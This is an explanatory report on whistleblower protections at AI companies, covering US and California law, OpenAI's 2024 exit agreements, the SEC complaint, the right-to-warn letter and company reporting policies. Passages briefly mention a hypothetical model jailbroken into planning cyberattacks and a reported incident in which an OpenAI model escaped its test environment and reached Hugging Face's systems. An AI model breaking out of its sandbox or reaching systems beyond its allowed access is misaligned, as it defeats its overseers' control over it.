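# Support across the political spectrum for whistleblower protections at AI developers

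## What whistleblower law protects and where it leaves AI workers exposed

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, to someone inside it or to an outside body. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers for such reports. Since 2024, politicians, commentators and company staff in the United States have pressed for these protections at companies that build advanced AI. Many of them disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether government should regulate it at all.

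Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from senators of both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, helped introduce the companion bill in the House of Representatives. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that Obernolte had also led the push for a provision to override state AI laws. It adds that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both libertarian-minded, had reacted favourably to SB 53, a California bill to protect AI staff who report severe risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who feared such risks had asked for similar protection in 2024. A broader California safety bill, SB 1047, split the field into two hostile camps that year before the governor vetoed it. *How to design AI whistleblower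 legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 nevertheless approved of SB 53.

Knowing how the law already protected AI workers before anyone wrote a statute for them helps in judging what these people agreed on.

### Who may report what, and to whom

*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, defines retaliation as any adverse action an employer takes against an employee for a protected activity, such as reporting wrongdoing. Firing, demotion and harassment all count. One specialist whom GAO interviewed described blacklisting as more harmful, since it can keep a person from finding work anywhere in the same field. A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and may win money or get the old job back.

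Not every honest report is protected. According to Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, lawmakers have to decide which workers the law covers, what they may report, and to whom. A report is a protected disclosure only if it meets the law's requirements on all three. An outside contractor who reports a clear crime to the right agency might still have no claim, because some statutes cover only employees. Ganz and Koch (2026) warned in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that the law can also exclude unpaid people, who are often among the best placed to notice a danger in an AI system. An employee who reports the same crime to a newspaper may have no claim either, if the statute doesn't cover reports to the press.

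Workers generally do not have to prove that they were right; a reasonable or good-faith belief is usually enough. American statutes differ on what that belief must be about, and the difference matters a great deal for AI workers. Some statutes are violation-only protections, which cover only reports that someone broke a law or regulation. Others also cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, whether or not anyone broke a law.

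### Federal law, one workforce at a time

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) noted in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, Congress first protected federal employees in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and strengthened those protections in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989.

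Federal employees have broader protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5 § 2302*, a manager may not punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes to be evidence of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reach the same conclusion. The employee's motive does not matter, and the report does not have to be in writing. Agencies may not enforce a non-disclosure agreement on their staff unless it states that whistleblower rights override it.

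Even this section of the law excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. Legal protection has also not guaranteed safety in practice. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* that the Trump administration had dismantled much of the system that upholds these rights since January 2025. In June 2026 the National Whistleblower Center (2026) opposed a proposed rule that it considers a breach of the 1989 Act. The rule would let agencies require employees to sign agreements covering any non-public information.

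No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Congress has made exceptions one industry at a time. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin traced these exceptions from nuclear energy in 1978 through airlines in 2000 to Wall Street in 2010. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces more than 20 of these laws. The fields that OSHA (2021) listed include aviation, trucking, food, nuclear power, pipelines, railways and securities, but not AI.

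Some of these industry laws cover reports of dangers as well as violations. Federal law protects a railway worker who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Congress has long protected some private employees who warn of lawful dangers, but it has never extended that protection to people who build AI models.

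AI workers can sometimes use laws written for other fields. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes workers who rely on patchy state laws or try to tie their concerns to the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud on investors. Workers whose companies have government contracts may also be protected. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a defence act for 2013 extended protection to contractors' staff, first as a pilot and permanently from 2016, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also concluded that public-sector protections may in some cases apply to private employees when the government buys AI from their company.

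Workers can report an AI company that misleads its customers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law and generally keeps tips confidential. But GAO found that the FTC has no statutory authority to protect the people who send tips, and that OSHA cannot take up their retaliation complaints either. In October 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act to change this. According to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, the bill would cover reports of violations of the laws that the FTC enforces, so it would not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

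### California's general statute

State law fills part of the gap. All 50 states have some anti-retaliation provisions, and a congressional research memo that GAO cites describes them in more than 1,400 entries. California matters most for AI because most of the people working on frontier models (the most capable ones) are employed there.

California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), the state's general whistleblower statute, gives public and private employees strong protection within its limits. They may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employer may not retaliate, even on the suspicion that an employee has reported or is about to. Employees may also refuse to take part in illegal activity. On top of other remedies, the employer owes a penalty of up to $10,000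 per employee for each violation, and a court can award a successful plaintiff reasonable lawyers' fees.

These protections cover only reports of violations. The employee must have good reason to think that what they are reporting breaks a statute or a federal, state or local regulation. A danger that involves no such violation does not qualify, however large. The statute also does not stop employers from acting against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

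Most other states have the same limit. Sayidali and colleagues named New York as the exception, but Illinois is also one. Its general whistleblower law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

Where no statute applies, a worker can fall back on the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy. But neither the worker nor a lawyer can easily predict how a particular court will rule, and the worker has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

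### A dangerous model and no clear crime

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the limits of these laws with a hypothetical case. An AI company trains a model that outperforms its competitors' latest releases. In a routine internal evaluation, safety testers find that with a little jailbreaking (prompts that get round its safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The testers believe these attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could easily circumvent, publicly misdescribes the test results, and releases the model. One of the testers confidentially tells a government agency, and the company fires the tester.

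Nobody can be sure before a disaster whether an AI company has broken the law, though afterward an inventive prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with the file-sharing service Napster, whose legality was unclear when it started in 1999. By the time courts had dealt with it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal position until 2005. AI models change faster than file-sharing technology did.

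The federal employees' law does not protect the tester, who works for a private company, although the tester's report is almost perfectly the kind it covers, since a model that can cripple infrastructure looks like a substantial and specific danger. The contractors' law might help if the company sells to the government, but it is uncertain whether it would cover a danger in a product on general sale. OSHA's industry laws do not cover AI companies as such. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it deals with complaints about safety at work.

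California's statute comes closer to protecting the tester. The tester is an employee and the agency is a permitted recipient, so protection depends only on what the tester reports. The statute protects a tester who can name a law and has reasonable cause to think the company broke it, even if a court later disagrees, but not one who can say only that the model is dangerous.

If the company's false statements about the tests misled investors, the tester could report them as fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees of certain companies who report securities fraud or violations of SEC rules, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Desk Aid* (2016). Luskin adds that AI employees can use the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company violates securities law in marketing its technology or seeking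 investors. If the company misled customers instead, the tester might go to the FTC. The FTC could not protect the tester, but California's statute, as worded, could, because it covers reports of federal violations to any government agency. Either way, the tester would have to present a warning about cyberattacks as a complaint about deception, which would not be possible if the company had released the same model without saying anything false about it.

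California has since enacted SB 53, which protects some reports of danger. According to Gantt, the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Tens of millions of dollars in damage falls far short, so the tester would need good reason to think that failing infrastructure would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

The test results could well be trade secrets, so a tester who wrongfully discloses them may face a lawsuit or even criminal charges as well as losing the job. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. That immunity also doesn't cover a tester who sees a danger but no violation.

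Bullock and Arnold doubted that the tester would have any legal recourse. Sayidali and colleagues later described a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They wrote that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

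In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, as FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A tester in California who used the portal and was identified would have the state's general whistleblower protection for reporting illegal practices, but no protection for reporting practices that were unsafe but legal.

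### Contracts that silence

Contracts can keep a worker quiet even where a statute would help. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. If the tester in the example were bound only by an NDA, they could still leave the company and argue from its published documents that its safeguards look weak, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid that too. OpenAI's exit paperwork, which caused a scandal in 2024, contained both.

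American courts usually let adults sign away their rights, but they sometimes refuse to enforce a contract against a genuine whistleblower on grounds of public policy. Some statutes go further. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using non-disparagement terms in exit agreements to stop people from disclosing acts in the workplace, but again only if those acts are unlawful.

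Most of the specialists whom GAO interviewed said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs discourage reports, because employees who sign them may not realise that a court would probably refuse to enforce them, and would have to pay a lawyer to find out. A worker who does know the law still risks being sued, and may face heavy legal fees even in a case the employer ought to lose. GAO drew these views from six organisations that it chose for their experience, so they are good evidence that such NDAs discourage reports, but they do not show how many reports are prevented.

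Some potential informants refused to cooperate with the FTC or held back, telling its officials that an NDA prevented them from talking. Other agreements required signers to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. People who had signed these sometimes answered the FTC's questions only after alerting the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. The SEC treats a restrictive agreement as a breach in itself, so it can act before any worker has taken the risk of speaking. In the 2024 fiscal year, it brought 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it does not cover a contract that deters a tester from telling another agency about a dangerous model.

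## OpenAI's exit agreements and the reaction in 2024

In mid-May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned in the same week. Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message. Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and explained several days later that OpenAI seemed to have moved away from a safety-focused culture. Other former employees said almost nothing, and outsiders began to guess why the two had left.

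On May 17, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. If they refused to sign it or later broke it, they could lose equity they had already earned.

### How the paperwork worked

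OpenAI, a private company, paid its staff partly in share-like units, and many employees earned more from the units than from their salaries. The units vested on a schedule, so they belonged to the employee after a certain time. People who work at start-ups generally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned and that an employer cannot take back.

Under paperwork that new employees signed, OpenAI could take back their equity units, including vested ones, if they did not sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, so a new recruit had little reason to worry about it. But the exit papers that OpenAI produced years later also included a lifelong ban on criticizing the company and a broad non-disclosure agreement.

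The company offered nothing new in exchange for the non-disclosure agreement. A contract normally needs "consideration", something of value that each side gives the other, so an employer might offer extra severance for a departing employee's silence. The following week, Vox published a second story by Piper, with exit documents in which the only consideration for the agreement was vested equity, which the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

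The employee also had to decide quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book". A week is little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a complex contract when millions of dollars may depend on it, and most of the former employees gave in and signed.

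One former employee who did not sign at first and sought legal advice received new documents with a different threat. Anyone who did not sign would be ineligible for future "tender events". Staff of a private company cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange, so they usually have to wait for the company to organise a sale, known as a tender offer. A former employee excluded from every sale would still own the units but might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could then have said truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

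The secrecy clause kept all this from people who might have objected earlier. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that followed Piper's reporting, said that hundreds of former employees were under the ban and argued that many current employees had not known about it. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticized OpenAI was content or bound by contract.

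### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, and he estimated in an online forum discussion that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the ability to criticize the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say, and he was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

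Simeon_c suggested raising money to repay part of the loss, so that others would be more willing to refuse to sign. Another participant thought paying for a lawsuit would be better, because the threat to vested equity seemed unlikely to hold up in court and a ruling would free everyone else who had signed. That may well have been right, but departing employees had only seven days to decide, too little time to get a ruling, so the threat was effective whether or not it was enforceable.

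By refusing to sign the exit agreement, Kokotajlo avoided any new obligations and kept the right to criticize OpenAI. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined the company.

### What OpenAI's leaders said and what they had signed

OpenAI did not comment before Piper's first story came out. Afterwards, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources took this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

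Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

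The documents that Vox obtained make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that explicitly required the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, dated April 10, 2023, which contained the same 60-day condition. They also let the company, at its sole discretion, reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it dismissed, and decide who could take part in tender offers. When Vox asked how these clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

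Altman's signatures do not prove that he knew about the clauses, because a chief executive can sign a long corporate document without reading all of it. Kwon's letter is harder to explain as an oversight because it stated the condition so plainly. But even if both men had overlooked the clauses, others at the company were using them that spring to press departing employees to sign.

Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions from staff about the agreements on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. If the company has kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity after all. OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released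 former employees from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

The exact scope of the release remained unclear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that many prominent safety researchers had not received the message. The commenter inferred this only from the absence of people confirming their release, and anyone still under the agreement could not have said so. By August OpenAI said it had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees". Yet NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported that Kwon's pledge to senators on July 31 still had exceptions.

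### The complaint to the SEC

In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and other companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding whistleblowers from contacting the agency. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on July 1 with a letter asking the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, for an immediate investigation. The whistleblowers gave the letter to Grassley's office as well, and The Washington Post reported on it on July 13.

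*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from Kohn's firm KKC, lists four alleged violations. The first is that the ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Read literally, the ban could have stopped a former employee from telling the agency that OpenAI had misled investors.

The second allegation was that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This would have defeated the purpose of a confidential tip, because the employee would have had to tell OpenAI about it first, and OpenAI could have refused consent.

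Kohn also objected to the secrecy of the agreements. A contract that breaks the SEC's rule is itself evidence of the violation, and an employee who may not reveal that it exists cannot easily hand it over. The last allegation was that OpenAI's agreements required employees to waive the payments the SEC can make to whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. Congress had created these awards to encourage reports and to give financial relief to people who may lose their careers by making them.

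*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) called the agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act and possible violations of federal obstruction of justice laws. Kohn was the complainants' lawyer, but the SEC had punished other companies for similar terms. In its first such case, in 2015, it sanctioned the engineering company KBR for requiring permission from company lawyers, even though KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact the people who had signed. Kohn relied on this precedent because OpenAI had already begun to change its paperwork. The letter to Gensler referred to "prior" agreements, and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* said it was not immediately clear whether they were still in effect.

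Kohn wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. He also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the agency, and to correct the culture of secrecy that the agreements had created. OpenAI responded publicly in July that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This addressed the first allegation, but OpenAI did not mention prior consent or the waiver of awards.

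The Associated Press asked the SEC about the complaint for its article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, but the agency did not immediately comment. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, and a complaint does not oblige it to bring a case.

### Grassley's letter and the company's reply

On August 1, Grassley wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions, with an answer due by August 15, and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how often employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it, which would have shown whether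 the alleged consent rule had ever blocked a report. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied through the press that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency. She added that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and updated its documents. Altman made a similar statement on X. According to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), OpenAI had not yet given Grassley's staff the employment documents they requested.

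Democrats were pressing OpenAI at the same time. On July 22 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, three other Democrats and an independent had sent Altman questions about safety and security. The senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by excluding them from tender offers (Schatz 2024). They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same. Kwon repeated in reply that the company would not cancel vested equity, but did not answer the question about tender offers.

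On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote that OpenAI was relying on its employee handbook, which allowed reports to any government agency, while the complaint concerned its contracts (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They asked which would govern if the two conflicted. An employee deciding whether to call the SEC would need to know, because a signed contract might forbid the call even if the handbook allowed it.

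### Pay, speech and access to regulators

Many of the people who objected had opposed such contracts long before ChatGPT became a concern. Kohn's firm had fought restrictive non-disclosure agreements since 1988. Grassley reminded Altman that he had opposed them for over a decade, and cited his earlier complaints about gag terms at federal agencies. Warren and Trahan had introduced bills to protect people who reported misconduct related to COVID-19 or took complaints to the SEC or the FTC. They could all apply the principle they already held about other employers to OpenAI.

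AI safety was part of the argument. Grassley cited reports that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week, while Warren and Trahan accused the company of putting profit first. Schatz and the other senators were concerned about national security and economic competitiveness. Kohn went furthest, quoting OpenAI's acknowledgement that the risks could be "existential", though he insisted that the complaint was not about halting AI development.

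But people could object to the exit agreements without accepting any of these concerns. Someone who thinks that talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense can still believe that a company should not take back earned pay to punish criticism. A conservative who opposes new AI rules can still want employees who witness fraud to be able to report it to the SEC without the company's permission. The exit agreements were therefore unusually easy for people with different politics to oppose together. Critics did not have to settle the harder question of whether the law should protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

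### What the promise left unchanged

OpenAI's promises meant that a former employee with a written release could criticize the company with much less fear of losing money. But the promises did not bind any other AI developer, and no new statute prevented OpenAI from writing stricter terms for future employees.

The SEC's rule and California's general statute had not changed, so they still did not protect a warning about a dangerous but lawful model. Employees such as Kokotajlo also remained bound by the confidentiality obligations they had accepted when they joined.

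If the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example had worked at OpenAI, the release would have allowed the tester to criticize the company publicly after leaving. But a tester who still worked there could have been fired, just as before, for privately telling an agency about the test results, because lifting the ban on criticism created no new right to sue over a dismissal.

Senator Grassley's 2025 bill would void any agreement to give up the rights it creates. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, lists the 2024 letter to Altman as background to the bill.

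## The right-to-warn letter and how the companies responded

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former employees from its ban on criticism, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had mostly concerned pay that employees had already earned and access to regulators. The signatories also asked AI companies to protect people who warn about dangers that involve no illegal conduct and, in some circumstances, people who take those warnings to the public.

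### Who signed and what they argued

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Kokotajlo had risked his equity in the company to stay free to criticize it. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, while Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic, still worked there. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees, so no current OpenAI employee signed by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

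The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction from a loss of control over AI systems. They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments, and no duty to share it with the public. The signatories said this left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company that might be at fault.

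The signatories wrote that whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". This was a fair description of California's general statute but a less accurate one of New York's.

### The four principles

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. These would have been voluntary promises, not new legal rights, so a company could have adopted all four immediately, without new legislation.

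Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase covers canceling a critic's equity, and arguably also letting the critic keep shares but excluding them from every sale. The principle covers only criticism related to risk, so an employer could still forbid a departing worker to disparage its managers on other subjects.

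The second principle would require a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise. Employees would need to be able to check that the company could not identify them, rather than rely on a promise that it would not try. Few employers voluntarily let an outside body receive such concerns.

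The third principle, on open criticism, would let employees raise concerns about risk with the same three recipients or with the public, under their own names if they liked, as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the safety tester's company released a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks. Under this principle, the tester could have argued in a newspaper that the safeguards were weak, but could not have published test results that were trade secrets.

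The last principle goes further by committing a company not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should try it first and go public only if it failed. Until then, employees should remain free to go public, so a tester at a company with no such process could publish without reporting to anyone else first.

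The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If a company read a tester's report and decided to release the model anyway, it might think it had dealt with the report, while the tester might call that a failure.

### Leaks, trust and missing details

OpenAI did not commit to the principles. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told The New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected more fully in a reply to the signatories, which the blogger thezvi reproduced at length in *OpenAI #8*.

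Achiam agreed that fields with serious risks usually develop whistleblower protections, but objected to the release of confidential information, because some of what frontier laboratories know could be dangerous if made public, whatever the motives of the person who released it. Achiam thought the letter would have let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, and that a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough.

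The letter partly addresses this. Under the principle, staff would have to use an adequate anonymous process before going public if their employer had built one, which gives companies a reason to build one. But Achiam was right that the employee would make the final judgement, because the signatories named nobody else to make it. The blogger thezvi strongly sympathised with the signatories and thought the other three principles should be uncontroversial, but wrote that this one "is asking a lot". The blogger suggested that a person who sees an extreme danger may have to break the rules and accept the consequences, and that others could later decide whether to forgive it.

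Achiam also feared damage to trust inside the laboratories. He said staff had long been free to talk publicly about AI catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not reveal confidential information. If colleagues came to see safety researchers as possible leakers, they might tell them less, and the people best able to spot a danger would be less informed about it. Thezvi doubted that confidentiality was the only limit, since current OpenAI employees did not speak in public as if they were free to discuss everything else. In a statement published the same day as the letter, Kokotajlo argued that it was dangerous to make researchers afraid when they were among the only people able to warn the public.

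Other critics complained that the warnings were vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more, but readers couldn't tell who had been silenced and who had little to report. Nanda partly cleared this up by explaining that the signature did not reflect any particular concern about a current or former employer. Nanda wanted every company trying to build AGI, not just OpenAI, to earn public trust by protecting the right to warn. On that reading, the signatories were asking for a way to give warnings and did not need to have a warning ready.

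Protecting trade secrets remained the companies' main argument when legislators considered whistleblower protections. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### What legislators took from the letter

Legislators have since taken up parts of the first three principles. Senator Grassley's bill would ban waivers, so a company could not use an exit agreement to block a report to the government, but it would not ban non-disparagement agreements in general. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to report regularly to their officers and directors on what comes through it. This is close to the anonymous route to the board that the signatories wanted, though it does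 not include an independent organisation.

SB 53 and Grassley's bill would also protect some reports of danger where no law has been broken, which addresses the complaint that the risks are not yet illegal. This is probably the most important of the letter's ideas to have reached legislation.

American legislators did not adopt the right to go public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted during a later dispute in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), noted that the law still does not protect California whistleblowers who tell the press or a private third party. He thought that disclosures to outside AI safety organisations probably should not be legally protected. Bullock has argued for stronger whistleblower laws since before SB 53 passed, so reluctance to protect outside disclosures is not confined to the companies.

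European law comes closer to what the signatories asked for. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive may protect a person who reports a breach of EU law to the media or a civil society group in limited circumstances. These include cases where an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, where the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, and where reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The directive specifies the kind of conditions that the letter left vague, but it applies to breaches of law, so it does not fully cover unregulated dangers.

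### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed violations of laws, regulations or company policies as examples of AI safety concerns, although the list was not meant to be complete. An employee worried about a model that complied with every rule therefore could not be sure that the policy applied.

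OpenAI (2026) replaced it on January 12 with a much longer policy that removes this doubt. An "AI Safety Concern" is now any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Employees can raise one anonymously through an externally hosted reporting line, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them. They may also report to government agencies or Congress without telling the company first, so the written policy resolves the 2024 complaint to the SEC about prior consent.

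The policy treats the two kinds of report differently. If an employee reports misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether someone broke a law or a company rule. If an employee reports an AI safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may then refer the matter to senior leaders or a safety committee of the board, but OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. If Bullock and Arnold's tester worked at OpenAI, the team might find that executives had read the test results and chosen to release the model anyway, and the policy would allow it to end its review there.

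OpenAI's policy covers former employees and public disclosure only in its appendix for the European Union, although the letter mentioned former employees in almost every principle. Elsewhere, the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct that colleagues should report. An employee in San Francisco who did what the letter's last principle allows would therefore be breaking the same policy that protects internal reports.

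The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, had reviewed the earlier version of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns and sent the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them and called it the most comprehensive of any frontier company's. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI still found no way for employees to appeal if they disagree with the outcome, and no clear guarantee that the compliance team is independent of executives. It also warned that such a policy may not be enforceable in court. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them for almost any reason, and employment contracts typically preserve that freedom regardless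 of internal policy.

In December 2025, Anthropic published the part of its whistleblowing policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also committed to monitoring whether the system works through internal and external reviews, which AIWI said no other frontier company had publicly promised. But an employee has to point to a breach of the framework. A danger that Anthropic did not foresee when writing the framework could therefore fall outside the published policy, much as a lawful danger falls outside a statute that protects only reports of legal violations. Anthropic had not published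 its policies for other kinds of misconduct at that time.

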